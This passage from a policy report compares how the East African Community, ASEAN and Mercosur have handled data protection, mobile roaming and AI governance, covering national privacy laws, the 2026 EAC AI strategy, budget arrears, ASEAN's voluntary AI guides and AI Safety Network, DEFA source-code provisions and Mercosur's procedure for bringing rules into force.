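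ECOWAS offers a rough comparison for this delay. After its binding act of 2010, the typical member without a law took about nine years to pass one. The EAC had five members when its ministers approved their recommendations that same year, and the third to legislate, Rwanda, took 11 years. A binding act may therefore have saved about two years. But the groups are small, and by 2018 Europe's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) was pushing governments in both regions to legislate.

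### How far the four national laws agree

All four laws give people rights over their data, require a legal ground for using it and set up a national supervisor. They differ more on the points that matter to foreign companies.

| Country | Transfers abroad | Registration | Largest fines for a company |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uganda (2019) | The destination must protect data at least as well as Uganda does, or the person must consent | Everyone who collects or processes personal data | 2% of annual turnover, by court order |
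| Kenya (2019) | The company must show the regulator its safeguards or rely on another ground, such as a contract | Required above a size threshold and in listed sectors | 5 million shillings (about $39,000) or 1% of turnover, whichever is lower |
| Rwanda (2021) | The company needs safeguards or another ground, and a certificate to store data abroad | Everyone who controls or processes personal data | 1% of worldwide turnover, or 5% of turnover for a crime |
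| Tanzania (2022) | The company needs a permit from the regulator | Everyone who collects or processes personal data | 100 million shillings (about $40,000), or up to 5 billion (about $2 million) for a crime |

The laws differ most in their penalties. For a company with worldwide sales of $100 billion, the largest administrative fine would be about $1 billion in Rwanda and $39,000 in Kenya. Kenya has the largest economy and the best-funded regulator of the four countries, but its maximum fine is smallest, relative to turnover, for the companies its regulator finds hardest to control.

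The regional text achieved little, as the rules on data transfers show. None of the four laws lets personal data move freely between members, although that is the rule a common market would gain most from. A company in Kampala must meet the same test to send customer records to Nairobi as to Singapore. Kenya's 2021 regulations accept some countries as safe, including those that have ratified the African Union's Malabo Convention, but membership of the Community does not qualify a country.

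Most of what the laws have in common probably comes from Europe. Kenya's law includes a provision on automated decisions. CIPIT's *East African Artificial Intelligence (AI) Policy Outlook Report* describes it as the part of the law most relevant to AI systems that set credit scores or decide who qualifies for public services. The GDPR has a similar provision, while the regional framework had only a few minimum duties. The Kenyan government also hoped a law close to European standards would attract technology investment.

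Some of the borrowing is from older European law. All four countries require companies to register with the regulator, as many European countries did under the EU's 1995 directive. The GDPR dropped that general duty. Uganda published its bill in 2015, before the EU adopted the GDPR. Registration is still useful to a small regulator because failure to register is easy to prove, and Uganda's regulator relied on such a failure in its decision against Google.

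The framework probably influenced the timetable and the people involved. Officials from five governments met repeatedly, compared drafts and learned which laws they lacked. Such exchanges have some value for low-capacity states, but they do not require a regional legal text, and they did not lead the four parliaments to adopt the same rule on transfers.

### The One Network Area

Before 2014, a call from Nairobi to Kigali could cost several times as much as one within Kenya, partly because governments surcharged incoming international calls. Travellers also paid to receive calls abroad. The presidents of Kenya, Rwanda and Uganda, who were already meeting separately about joint infrastructure, pressed for a single roaming area. Community ministers adopted a common framework for it in 2014.

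Under the tariff rule, an operator may charge its customers at most 10 US cents a minute for a call within the roaming area, and may charge another operator at most 7 cents for handling one. Travellers pay nothing to receive calls from within the area. Governments give up their surcharges on regional calls but can keep them on calls from elsewhere.

Kenya, Rwanda and Uganda put the roaming rule into effect between late 2014 and early 2015. South Sudan followed during 2015, a year before it joined the Community. Tanzania and Burundi took part in the decision but did not apply the rule at first, and Tanzania still had not done so years later.

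Prices on the main routes fell by more than half, and operators reported that traffic grew several times over within months. The price figures are more reliable because tariffs are public, whereas the traffic figures are the operators' own and cover a short period. Part of the growth was probably calls that had previously used illegal routes. Fraudsters had been using racks of SIM cards to pass off international calls as local ones and avoid the surcharge, and cheaper legal calls made this less profitable.

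The exemption for regional calls also let carriers cheat by relabelling a call from Europe as a Kenyan one to avoid the surcharge. Customers and regulators complained that some operators were again charging more than the cap. The cap applied only to voice calls, so mobile data stayed expensive for travellers. Uganda charges excise duty of 9 cents a minute on incoming international calls, and its tax law exempted calls from Kenya, Rwanda and South Sudan by name, so adding a country to the roaming area required changing Ugandan tax law as well as a regional decision.

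Even with these disputes, the roaming area did more in a few months than the cyberlaw framework did in ten years. One reason is that a regulator can check compliance by making a phone call, without needing an expert to judge whether a safeguard is "adequate". Each country also had only a few operators to supervise, all of which needed its licence. Some belonged to groups such as MTN and Airtel, which had networks in several of the countries and could arrange part of the change internally. The telecoms regulators already existed, so nobody had to fund a new office. The governments gave up some tax revenue, but they and their voters could see the benefit within months.

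ECOWAS tried to do more through a regulation for all its members, and progress was much slower. The East African roaming area started with three governments that wanted it, and I suspect that matters more than the legal form.

Few AI rules are as easy to check as a price. Model providers usually hold no local licence, but the banks and telecoms operators that deploy their models do. A similarly narrow rule could require these companies to report any serious failure of an AI system to their existing regulator within three days, and participating governments could exchange the reports. This would help governments find out about incidents, but would not reveal a model's capabilities before something goes wrong.

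### The AI steps of 2026

The Community began to act on AI at a conference in Kigali that opened on 30 March 2026. On the first day it launched the EAC AI Alliance, which brings together governments, universities, companies and donors. It also launched a network of universities for AI education and research that day, which EAC Germany's *The East African Community Takes a Defining Step* (2026) describes as the basis for a later centre of excellence in AI.

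On 1 April the ministers adopted a declaration containing 15 resolutions, according to Daniel (2026) in *East Africa agrees on 15 resolutions to advance AI*. They supported national AI policies aligned with a regional strategy and called for a Regional Centre of Excellence for Emerging Technologies. They also endorsed a Regional AI Technologies Fund that would combine public and private money, and agreed to invest in shared computing, data centres and cloud systems. On regulation, they committed to a risk-based approach, transparency, accountability and harmonised data governance, according to Benamara (2026) in *East African Community Unveils Regional Framework to Accelerate Artificial Intelligence Development*. These are commitments of principle, and the declaration does not appear to create a regulator or impose any duty on model providers.

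Next, experts from all eight members met in Kampala in early May to validate the AI strategy for 2026 to 2031, which meant agreeing on a text to send to ministers. Okitela, in *EAC regional validation meeting discusses AI strategy implementation*, reports that the organisers also expected the meeting to produce financing commitments and a roadmap with responsibilities and deadlines. EAC Germany's *EAC in the Global AI Discourse* (2026) says the strategy covers policy alignment, data flows between members, joint research and shared infrastructure, with an emphasis on skills and work. According to CIPIT, one aim of the regional approach is to let lower-capacity members benefit from AI too.

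Sectoral ministers for education, science and technology adopted the strategy at a meeting from 27 to 31 October, according to The Observer's *EAC ministers approve AI module for university students* (2026). However, Whitehead's *East African Community Moves Towards Regional AI Strategy* (2026) still described it as a draft before ministers on 17 November. The Observer's account is probably more reliable, since it gives the dates of the meeting and lists the other strategies adopted there.

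The table separates what ministers have decided from what someone is paying for.

| Measure | Decision by November 2026 | Money |
|---|---|---|
| AI strategy, 2026 to 2031 | Sectoral ministers adopted it in October | German support for drafting, but no announced budget for carrying it out |
| AI Alliance | Launched in March | German development ministry |
| University AI network | Ministers approved it in October | Support through the Alliance |
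| Centre of excellence | Ministers called for one in April | None announced |
| AI Technologies Fund | Ministers endorsed it in April | None announced |
| Shared computing and data centres | Ministers agreed to invest in April | None announced |

The university network has progressed furthest. It was already open to applications in March and was launched at a Nairobi conference in August (Whitehead, 2026, *IUCEA Launches Regional AI Network of Universities and 2026-2031 Strategic Plan*), about three months before ministers formally approved it at their October meeting. They also approved an introductory AI course for all university students and three texts on AI for teacher training.

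East African innovators have received modest funding. Sixteen businesses received $10,000 each around the Kigali conference, according to *EAC Countries Agree to Create Regional AI Fund, Push for Digital Sovereignty* (Agaba, 2026), and a student competition offered $30,000 in prizes. *EAC and Germany Launch Second AI4EAC Challenge Targeting 20,000 East Africans* (Whitehead, 2026) reports that the Community and the German government launched the competition's second round in August and aim to reach 20,000 people.

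Nearly all of these measures involve training, research or promotion. They could eventually produce people who can examine AI models, but graduates of regional AI courses may well take jobs elsewhere, such as at banks. None of the measures gives a regional body the job of testing models or handling incidents.

Meanwhile, member states have been making their own policies. Rwanda adopted a national AI policy in 2023 and has a Responsible AI Office, while Kenya launched a strategy in March 2025. In 2026 a Kenyan senator introduced an AI bill and the government published a draft policy for comment. Tanzania and Uganda are still drafting their strategies, according to CIPIT. The regional strategy could help those two, and perhaps Burundi and South Sudan more. But if Kenya passes its bill first, neighbours may copy it, much as the four governments borrowed from Europe on data protection.

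### Arrears and donors

The Community cannot pay for its existing institutions, let alone a new one. Its 2025–26 budget was $109.3 million, with $67.7 million due from members and $41.6 million, or 38%, from donors (Kamanzi, 2026, *EAC Adopts New Funding Model*). In 2024–25, Burundi paid 19% of the amount it owed, DR Congo 14%, Somalia about half and South Sudan 7%, according to The Standard's *How East African Community's expansion has triggered financial troubles* (2026). By April 2026 members had paid only 36.6% of what they owed for 2025–26, and arrears had reached about $90 million.

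Conflict explains part of this, but The Standard also suggests that some members doubt the benefits of belonging. Because of the shortage, the Community has laid off staff, its court has a backlog, and its Assembly has had to skip sittings, so even a government that wanted a binding AI Act would have trouble getting a bill debated.

The heads of state changed the contribution formula in March 2026. Since 1 July, members have split half of the total equally and the other half according to income per person. By Kamanzi's figures, the equal half comes to about $4.2 million per country, and Kenya's total bill to roughly $14 million. Citizen Digital's *President Ruto bows out as EAC Chair, hands over to Museveni* reports that the summit also cancelled half of all arrears and gave members two years to pay the rest.

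The new formula requires less of the poorest members, but still far more than they have been paying. South Sudan paid about $0.5 million in 2024–25, or seven per cent of its bill of around $7 million, and its equal share alone is now eight times what it paid. Kim Gai, a South Sudanese member of the Assembly, warned in June that the country's debt could reach $24 million even after the waiver, according to *South Sudan's EAC debt could rise to 24 million dollars, lawmaker warns* (Atem, 2026).

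The summit put some pressure on governments that had not paid. It told ministers to finalise a schedule of sanctions for non-payment, and it gave the post of secretary-general to a Tanzanian although it was South Sudan's turn. It also cut the quorum for meetings from all members to two thirds, so ministers can now meet without every government present. This should make it easier to reach decisions on the AI strategy. But a bill still needs the assent of every head of state, including those whose governments have not paid.

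Results since then have been mixed. Tanzania had paid its full contribution for 2026–27 by August, but a Tanzanian member of parliament said that members of the regional Assembly had gone six months without allowances, according to Daily News' *Tanzania clears EAC contributions* (2026). That month the Council of Ministers lifted a recruitment freeze and told the Secretariat to advertise 69 priority posts, the East African Community announced. In October, Africa Intelligence's *New wave of turmoil paralyses East African Community* (2026) still described the bloc as burdened by debt and said it had failed to repair its finances.

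Donors fill the gap and influence what the Community does first. UNCTAD helped write the cyberlaw framework, and Germany supported the AI strategy and funds the Alliance. This help made both texts possible, but the AI projects that get funded are mostly those that suit a development agency, such as training and competitions. A foreign government may be less willing to pay for investigations of AI companies, some of which may be from its own country. Donor projects are also temporary, which makes them a poor fit for a regulator that needs the same specialists year after year.

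A joint testing centre on the American scale would add about 9% to the Community's budget. If members split the cost equally, each share would be more than twice what South Sudan paid in total towards its dues in 2024–25. A cheaper option would be for national regulators to lend one another specialists for particular assessments, as they already do for medicines. Kenya, Rwanda and Uganda could start without waiting for the other members.

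## ASEAN: from voluntary guides to a binding digital agreement

ASEAN has a standing formula that lets willing members go ahead of the rest. Governments in East and West Africa improvised a similar arrangement when they cut roaming charges. ASEAN had little digital law to apply its formula to, because most of its texts on data and AI are voluntary, but on 14 November 2026 its members signed a binding Digital Economy Framework Agreement (DEFA). The older texts have mainly served as models for governments and firms. The new agreement could do more, but its AI provisions are probably among its weakest, and it may also limit what regulators can inspect.

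### Why ASEAN prefers soft law

The ASEAN Charter, in force since 2008, requires members to decide by consultation and consensus. Officials revise a text until no government objects, so any of the eleven members can weaken a proposal or block it. If they cannot agree, the Charter lets the heads of government choose another way of deciding at a summit, but they would have to agree on that too.

Members also promise not to interfere in one another's internal affairs. After Myanmar's army seized power in 2021, ASEAN kept the generals away from its summits but did not suspend the country, whereas ECOWAS suspends members after coups. A regional office that told Vietnam's ministries how to supervise a chatbot would break with this practice of non-interference. ASEAN has no parliament that can pass laws and no court that hears citizens' complaints. Its Secretariat in Jakarta organises meetings and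 monitors agreements. Members fund it in equal shares, which keeps its budget close to what the poorest can afford.

Soft law also suits ASEAN because its members differ so much. Singapore's output per person is roughly sixty times Myanmar's, and the governments include democracies, one-party states and an absolute monarchy. A privacy law strict enough for Singapore would need an authority that Laos could hardly staff, and it would restrict ministries that are used to handling citizens' records as they like. With a voluntary guide, Singapore can start at once and Laos can endorse the text without taking on any obligation, though nobody can then complain if Laos does nothing.

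ASEAN does make binding trade agreements, and its Charter lets members carry out economic commitments at different speeds under a formula called "ASEAN Minus X". Members that are ready start first, while the others get more time to adopt the same obligations, according to the Asia Pacific Foundation of Canada's *What ASEAN's New Digital Architecture Means for Canada*. All members must still agree on the text beforehand, so the formula shortens the wait after signature but does not stop a reluctant government from weakening the rules during negotiations.

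### Data protection and telecoms

ASEAN's telecoms ministers adopted a Framework on Personal Data Protection in November 2016. Its principles cover consent, accuracy, security, people's access to their own data, transfers abroad, retention and accountability. It records the participants' intentions and creates no obligations under national or international law. Governments may exempt whole sectors and their own activities. Unlike the ECOWAS act of 2010, the framework does not require an independent authority.

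Seven of the eleven members now have general data protection rules. Malaysia passed its law in 2010 and the Philippines and Singapore passed theirs in 2012, before the framework existed. Thailand followed in 2019, Indonesia in 2022, Vietnam by decree in 2023 and Brunei in 2025. Thailand's act took full effect only in 2022. Laos has had a narrower law on electronic data since 2017, but the OECD's *Transitioning ASEAN Towards the AI Era* still groups it with Cambodia and Myanmar as countries where a lack of data regulation may restrict the use of data for AI. Timor-Leste has no general law either.

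When ministers adopted the framework, seven of ASEAN's then ten members had no general data protection law. Brunei, the fourth of the seven to pass one, took nine years, about as long as the typical ECOWAS member took under a binding act. The comparison is rough, because Southeast Asian governments are richer on average and could copy the GDPR for most of the period, but making the rules binding seems to have done little to speed up legislation.

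In January 2021 digital ministers approved a more practical tool, model contract clauses for sending personal data across borders. A company in Bangkok that sends customer records to a contractor in Manila can paste the clauses into their contract. The sender confirms that it collected the data lawfully, and the contractor promises to use the data only for the agreed purpose, keep it secure and report any breach. A second version covers recipients that decide for themselves how to use the data. The parties may adapt either version. They can also choose whether to let the people whose data is sent sue under the contract, a right that Europe's equivalent clauses make compulsory.

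The clauses are useful to low-capacity states because they do not depend on a regulator. A company in Phnom Penh can promise its Singaporean client to protect data even though Cambodia has no general privacy law, and the client can sue if it breaks the promise. Singapore's regulator and Thailand's transfer rules accept the clauses as sufficient grounds for sending data abroad, which gives firms a reason to adopt them. The European Union and ASEAN published a joint guide comparing their two sets of clauses, with examples of company practice. But there is little evidence that companies use the clauses, and nobody has a count because firms sign these contracts privately and file them nowhere. The clauses probably matter least for advanced AI, since a bank that buys access to an American model will usually have to accept the provider's own terms on data.

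ASEAN's telecoms record follows a similar pattern. An arrangement from the early 2000s lets a regulator accept equipment tests by laboratories in another member state, so manufacturers need not repeat them in every market. Members opt in when they are ready, and they can accept test reports first and full certificates later. Singapore and Malaysia agreed in 2011 to cut the price of roaming calls by up to 30%. ASEAN's later roaming framework is voluntary and sets no common cap, whereas the East African limit is 10 US cents a minute.

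### The AI guides and the roadmap

ASEAN's digital ministers published the Guide on AI Governance and Ethics in February 2024. It is meant for companies and public bodies that build or use AI, and it sets no rules for governments to enforce. ASEAN had shown a draft to firms including Meta, IBM and Google while European officials were urging Asian governments to adopt binding rules like Europe's.

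The guide lists seven principles, including transparency, fairness, security and accountability, and turns them into management steps. A hospital following it would first make named staff responsible for an AI system. It would then estimate how likely and how serious any harm from the system would be, and choose a level of human supervision to match. For example, a doctor might have to approve every diagnosis but only occasionally check the software that books appointments. The hospital would also test the system before use, monitor it afterwards, and tell patients about it. An annex provides a risk assessment questionnaire, which is probably the most useful part for an organisation without specialists.

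The guide dealt with conventional AI, such as systems that score or classify. In 2025 the ministers added an expanded guide on generative AI, which covers the models behind chatbots and image generators. The risks it lists include confident mistakes, deepfakes, leaks of confidential data and copyright infringement. Its recommendations, which do not bind model providers, fall under nine headings, including incident reporting, third-party testing, security, labels that show where content came from, and safety research. It calls on governments and companies to consider how developers and deployers should share responsibility.

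Both guides closely follow frameworks that Singapore had already written for its own companies. This is an efficient way to pool capacity, because one government with many specialists does the drafting and ten others can use the result. It also means the advice is designed for companies with compliance departments and a regulator that understands AI, which suits Singapore better than Laos. ERIA's *Harnessing AI for ASEAN's Future*, a brief from a Jakarta research institute that works for the region's governments, counts the guide as progress but still finds fragmented policies and uneven readiness among members.

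The ASEAN Responsible AI Roadmap for 2025 to 2030, a planning document for governments, is voluntary like the guides. A Working Group on AI Governance looks after the guides and handles ASEAN's contacts on AI with outside parties. According to the law firm Crowell & Moring's summary, *ASEAN Digital Ministers' Meeting 2026*, the group's plans for 2026 included training and a public-private dialogue with support from ASEAN's fund for information technology. Some members have moved beyond voluntary guidance on their own. Vietnam has an AI law, and Malaysia and Indonesia plan binding rules.

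### The AI Safety Network

ASEAN (2025) declared the establishment of an AI Safety Network (ASEAN AI SAFE) at the Kuala Lumpur summit on 26 October 2025. MyDIGITAL's *Malaysia Champions the ASEAN AI Safety Network* (2025) describes the network as one of Malaysia's economic priorities during its year as ASEAN chair.

The ASEAN AI Safety Network may share knowledge, coordinate research, train officials and help members develop national and regional safeguards. According to CADE's *ASEAN launches AI Safety Network to coordinate regional standards and risk management*, it is voluntary and non-binding, and it supports existing ASEAN bodies, including the Working Group on AI Governance. None of these functions would let it demand documents from a model provider or order a product off the market. It could probably arrange tests if members and a provider agreed, and some governments in the region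 already test models together.

The declaration did not settle funding. The leaders told digital ministers to work out a sustainable funding model and asked Malaysia to write a detailed proposal. Cost should not be the main obstacle. If the eleven members split it equally, each would pay about $0.9 million a year for a testing centre on the American scale, which is trivial for Indonesia or Thailand but noticeable for Timor-Leste. Singapore, which already has an AI safety institute, could contribute staff instead of money.

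Before the ministers met, the US-ASEAN Business Council, an American business association, described a plan for a headquarters in Malaysia in early 2026, a dedicated secretariat, and a governing council of senior ASEAN officials. In January 2026 the digital ministers endorsed the declaration, and Malaysia's digital minister, Gobind Singh Deo, announced that the secretariat would be in Kuala Lumpur, according to Bernama's *ASEAN AI Safety Network Secretariat To Be Based In Kuala Lumpur* (2026). ASEAN does not appear to have announced a budget, staff or a first project since then, and there is no good evidence that the Network is operating.

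### What members signed in Manila

Members began negotiating DEFA in September 2023. In October 2025, after 14 rounds, economic ministers announced that they had settled most of it, and senior officials resolved the last disputes in May 2026. DEFA replaces a narrower 2019 agreement on electronic commerce. It also goes well beyond ASEAN's earlier work programme on digital integration, which did not cover source code, AI or data localisation (rules requiring companies to store data in the country). Singapore's own digital agreements already covered these subjects, according to ERIA's *Prospects for Accelerating Digital Integration*.

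The agreement's text does not appear to be public. The British industry association techUK noted in June 2026 that it had not been published, civil society groups were still asking for it in September, and labour groups criticised the lack of transparency just after the signing. ASEAN normally publishes its signed agreements, so this one should appear before it takes effect.

Until then, outsiders have to rely on official summaries and earlier forecasts. ASEAN (2026) listed the agreement's subjects when negotiations ended, and Singapore's deputy prime minister, Gan Kim Yong, explained parts of it at the signing, as Cepeda (2026) reported in *ASEAN states sign Digital Economy Framework Agreement*. The most detailed forecast is *ASEAN Digital Economy Framework Agreement Substantially Concluded* (2026), which Japan's trade promotion agency, JETRO, wrote a year before the signing. techUK wrote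 *ASEAN Concludes the Digital Economy Framework Agreement (DEFA)* just after the negotiations. The table separates official accounts from outside ones.

| Subject | Official accounts | Outside accounts before the signing |
|---|---|---|
| AI | The agreement covers AI among emerging technologies | JETRO expected shared principles and training, with no binding duties |
| Data flows | Ready countries can open particular sectors, with safeguards for privacy, business secrets and national security | techUK expected a ban on "unnecessary" data localisation and mutual recognition of privacy laws |
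| Source code | No detail | JETRO reported protection against forced disclosure, with national security exceptions |
| Disputes | No detail | Asia Pacific Foundation of Canada expected governments to rely more on coordination than on formal dispute settlement |
| Start | 180 days after signing | JETRO expected late 2027 or 2028 |

The AI provisions are probably soft law inside a binding treaty. Negotiators had largely finished them by October 2025, along with those on talent, competition and cybersecurity. The Asia Pacific Foundation of Canada points out that the subjects they finished early were generally less sensitive, and members could agree on broad principles and cooperation. If the AI text had required Indonesia or Vietnam to change its laws, it would probably have taken as long to negotiate as the text on data flows.

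The data provisions took longer and could achieve more. Mutual recognition would resemble the EU's adequacy decisions, in which the European Commission confirms that another country protects personal data well enough for companies to send data there without extra safeguards. If it works, a company in Kuala Lumpur could send customer records to Manila as easily as to Penang. None of the four East African privacy laws grants neighbours such a right. But JETRO expected the agreement's exceptions to follow those in the Regional Comprehensive Economic Partnership (RCEP), a trade pact between ASEAN and five of its partners, including China and Japan. Under RCEP, each government decides for itself whether a restriction on data is necessary. An exception that broad would let Indonesia, Vietnam and Thailand keep their localisation rules, as JETRO predicted they would.

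Formal enforcement between governments looks unlikely, whatever the final text provides. ASEAN has had a dispute procedure for its economic agreements for decades, but no member appears to have taken a case through it. Governments that want to avoid a public quarrel settle privately or drop the matter. A company harmed by a broken commitment would need its own government to raise the issue.

Counting 180 days from the signing, the agreement would take effect on 13 May 2027, but it may well start then for some members and later for others. Cruz, writing in the Philippine newspaper BusinessWorld in March 2026, quoted a trade official as saying that the Philippines would have to ratify the agreement and that other members had their own approval procedures. The 2019 agreement on electronic commerce took nearly three years to enter into force.

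ASEAN Minus X should help with that. For example, Gan said, countries prepared to allow data flows in a particular sector could start together and let others join later, so as to progress "not at the slowest member". Gan's examples of first projects were digital payments, digital identities for businesses and electronic trade documents. None of them concerns AI, but the same clause might let, say, Singapore, Malaysia and Thailand agree to exchange reports of serious AI failures without waiting for the rest.

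### Source code and access to AI systems

Source code is the instructions programmers write to make software work, and companies usually keep it secret. Trade agreements forbid governments to demand it as a condition for selling the software in their markets, to stop states from forcing foreign firms to hand over their technology. However, regulators may need to read the code to find out whether a program discriminates, misuses data or is unsafe.

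DEFA probably bans forced disclosure of source code. JETRO reported such a ban in November 2025 and compared its wording to RCEP's, which is odd because RCEP only commits members to discuss source code. A month later, two ERIA researchers, Mahusin and Prilliadi (2025), were still advising negotiators on how to draft the provision. Their brief, *Shaping Source Code Provision in DEFA*, recommended a ban on forced disclosure together with explicit rights of access for regulators and courts.

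How much a ban on requiring access to source code limits regulators depends on its exceptions, and Mahusin and Prilliadi show that existing agreements differ widely. The CPTPP, a trans-Pacific trade pact, lets a government require changes to code to comply with the law, but does not guarantee the right to see the code first. Singapore's digital agreements with Australia, Britain and South Korea allow access for investigations, enforcement and court cases. The EU's agreement with Singapore also allows access before a product reaches the market, for example when an authority checks a high-risk system. Some recent texts, including an upgraded trade agreement between ASEAN, Australia and New Zealand, contain no binding rule on source code.

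An ordinary ban on demanding source code would still allow much oversight of advanced AI. A language model's behaviour depends largely on its weights, the billions of numbers that a computer adjusts during training. Programmers do not write these numbers, so the weights probably fall outside the usual meaning of source code. Britain's institute tests models with prompts, which does not require the code. A government could probably still demand incident reports or safety test results.

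The ban would matter more in a detailed investigation. If a lending system offered worse terms to one ethnic group, for example, the regulator might want to see how the developer filtered the training data, and the answer may be in the code. Singapore's agreements with Britain and South Korea also protect algorithms "expressed in that source code". If DEFA used similar wording, a developer might refuse to explain its training method as well. Mahusin and Prilliadi warn that such broad secrecy could weaken public accountability in finance, health care and public services. The European Commission's access to general-purpose models, by contrast, includes their source code. An ASEAN member that wanted the same power, especially as a condition for entering its market, might need an exception like the one in the EU's agreement with Singapore.

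The usual clause also protects only software owned by a person or company from another country in the agreement, a limit that receives less attention. If DEFA follows this model, OpenAI in San Francisco could not invoke the clause unless a subsidiary in Singapore or another member state owned the software. The ban would mostly protect Southeast Asian developers from their neighbours' regulators. Governments would remain free, at least under DEFA, to make demands of the American and Chinese companies that build the strongest models.

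Brunei, Malaysia, Singapore and Vietnam already accept the CPTPP ban, so another one would change little for them. It would change more for members with few such commitments, including the four poorest. They have no staff who could read a frontier developer's code today, so they would lose little at first, but they would give up a power they might later want to use with borrowed experts.

Some members already have access rules that a carelessly drafted agreement could weaken. Indonesia requires suppliers of custom software for public bodies to hand over the source code or leave it with a third party for safekeeping. Malaysian investigators can obtain code with a magistrate's warrant, and Thai agencies can disclose trade secrets when public health or safety requires it. Most trade agreements exclude software made for governments, and the same exclusion here would protect Indonesia's rule.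 The Malaysian and Thai powers are less clearly protected without an explicit exception for investigations and the public interest.

### Objections from civil society

On 23 October 2025, the day before ministers announced that they had settled most of the agreement, a coalition of digital rights, labour and consumer groups sent them a joint letter. The groups' main complaint was that negotiators had not consulted the public or given it access to drafts, according to Consumers Association of Penang's *ASEAN Civil Society Urges Transparency and Public Engagement* (2025). They also feared that the agreement would strengthen the dominant technology companies and put data flows ahead of privacy. They wanted governments to keep the power to audit source code and algorithms in finance, telecoms, energy and transport, according to Foundation for Media Alternatives' *ASEAN Civil Society Urges Transparency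 and Public Engagement*. Mahusin and Prilliadi, who work for an institute close to the governments, wanted much the same audit power.

Once the negotiations were over, the main dispute was about publishing the pact's text. In September, *Civil society groups question ASEAN's digital economy pact* (Liang, 2026) reported that groups wanted the text released and safeguards strengthened for privacy, workers and governments' freedom to regulate. On 15 November, the *Daily Tribune* reported criticism from labour groups, including a call for public consultations.

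Governments have answered some of these points, though only indirectly. ASEAN's statement in May described the agreement as a tool for development as well as trade, and promised that more people would share the benefits. On privacy, Gan said that data flows would be subject to safeguards. Gan also told reporters that governments would need to engage the private sector, especially small businesses, in implementing the agreement. None of this addresses algorithm audits or explains why citizens could not read the agreement. Trade negotiators usually keep drafts secret so that they can exchange concessions without pressure at home. This is reasonable while talks continue but much harder to defend after the signing, particularly where parliaments still have to approve the text.

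### What Laos, Cambodia, Myanmar and Timor-Leste get

The clearest benefit for the four poorest members is extra time. Under ASEAN Minus X, they can sign now and take on some obligations later, and JETRO expected the less developed members to need five to ten years. The delay protects small ministries from duties they cannot carry out, but it does not give them more staff. If a country keeps postponing, its neighbours may settle the practical details without it.

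Mutual recognition gives countries without a privacy law a reason to pass one, since the others would otherwise have nothing to recognise. Cambodia could gain easier access to data and customers in Singapore by passing a law and setting up an authority. That is a more concrete reward than the 2016 framework offered or than ECOWAS members received for complying with their binding act. Until Cambodia has a law and an authority, its firms will probably still need contracts with safeguards, while firms in Thailand or the Philippines may not.

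The provisions on the movement of skilled workers could also help. The OECD found that barriers to foreign AI specialists are high in Laos, Myanmar, Cambodia and Brunei. If those countries eased them, a regulator in Vientiane could more easily hire an engineer from Malaysia for a year. More engineers might leave than arrive, though, because salaries are much higher in Singapore. JETRO also doubted that the agreement could do much about work permits and the recognition of qualifications, which determine whether workers can move.

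Timor-Leste had the least influence over the agreement. It joined ASEAN on 26 October 2025, two days after ministers announced that the agreement was mostly complete, and took part as a member only in the final stage, after negotiators had largely finished the AI provisions.

ASEAN expects the agreement to narrow development gaps and support economies at different stages. Its May statement does not mention any funding or advisers that poorer members could call on. For AI, ASEAN's voluntary offers are still more useful. A Laotian bank can use the 2024 guide's questionnaire without waiting for a law, and officials in Dili or Phnom Penh could learn from Singaporean and Malaysian colleagues through the AI Safety Network, once it has staff and a budget.

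## Mercosur: rules that wait for every member's approval

Unlike ASEAN Minus X, which lets willing members start early, Mercosur's ordinary procedure puts a rule into effect between the members only when all of them have written it into national law. Argentina, Brazil, Paraguay and Uruguay accepted this in 1994 in the Ouro Preto Protocol, the treaty that set out the bloc's institutions. Even minor rules can take years, so governments often sign separate agreements that bind only the members that ratify them. The agreement to end roaming charges took that route and still needed more than six years to bind all four countries. The European Union has probably done more than Mercosur itself to align its members' data protection laws, and Mercosur's AI texts are all non-binding.

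### How a rule comes into force

Three Mercosur bodies can adopt binding rules. The Common Market Council, made up of foreign and economy ministers, issues decisions. The Common Market Group, the executive body, issues resolutions, and the Trade Commission issues directives on trade policy. National officials staff all three, and every member state must be present and agree to adopt a rule.

To reach consensus, members often drop whatever they disagree about. In June 2025 the Group removed the disputed points from a draft setting maximum amounts of lead and cadmium in yerba mate, the tea that much of the region drinks, after two further rounds of talks had failed, according to the meeting's minutes, MERCOSUR's *CXXXV Reunión Ordinaria del Grupo Mercado Común* (2025). Non-binding texts need consensus too. At the same meeting, Brazil, Paraguay and Uruguay asked for quick approval of a recommendation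 on ecological farming that had been waiting since 2023.

Once the members agree on a rule, each government incorporates it into national law by its own procedure, which may be a ministerial order, a presidential decree or an act of Congress. It then notifies the Secretariat in Montevideo. After the last notification, the Secretariat informs all the members, and the rule takes effect in all of them 30 days later. A member whose law needs no change does not have to incorporate the rule. When MERCOSUR (2023) abolished a reserved range of telecoms numbers, for example, only Argentina, Paraguay and Uruguay had to incorporate the resolution.

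Brazil and Uruguay would have found it hard to accept rules with direct effect, because their constitutions, unlike Argentina's and Paraguay's, do not clearly allow for a legal order above the state. Waiting for everyone also protects small members. Paraguay, for example, does not have to open its market or pay for new inspections while Brazil puts off doing the same.

Waiting for every member delays rules even when nobody seems to object to them. In November 2022 the Group agreed that drivers crossing a border could show their vehicle documents on a phone, if the countries concerned had arranged a way to check them. Members were to incorporate the resolution by 16 May 2023. Brazil did so on 18 December 2025, 31 months late. Its decree appeared in the same issue of the Diário Oficial da União as *Decreto nº 12.782, de 18 de dezembro de 2025* (2025), which deals with roaming.

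Scholars who counted Mercosur's rules in the 2000s generally found that about half of those needing incorporation into national law had not come into force. The figure is old and depends on which rules they included, and some of the rules not in force had become obsolete. Members have a standing group on incorporation, and in June 2025 the Common Market Group told five of its working groups, including the one on communications, to put updating existing rules on the agenda of every meeting.

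Failing to incorporate a rule breaches the treaty. Argentina brought a case against Brazil for not incorporating common rules on pesticides, and an arbitration tribunal found against Brazil in 2002. But a company has to persuade its own government to bring such a case, and a government with its own backlog of unincorporated rules has little reason to sue a neighbour.

Members can avoid waiting for the last government by signing an agreement that binds only the members that ratify it. The procurement protocol, which opens government contracts to firms from other members, has worked this way. It took effect between Brazil and Uruguay in August 2024 and for Argentina in January 2026, according to Argentina's national procurement office (ONC, 2026). Paraguay had not ratified it by February 2026, according to the law firm Marval's *Argentina* (2026).

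| Text | Adopted or signed | In force |
|---|---|---|
| Procurement protocol | 2017 | August 2024 for the first two members |
| Roaming agreement | July 2019 | November 2025 for Brazil, the last to ratify |
| Trade facilitation agreement | December 2019 | February 2026 for Brazil and Argentina |
| Interim trade agreement with the EU | January 2026 | May 2026, provisionally |

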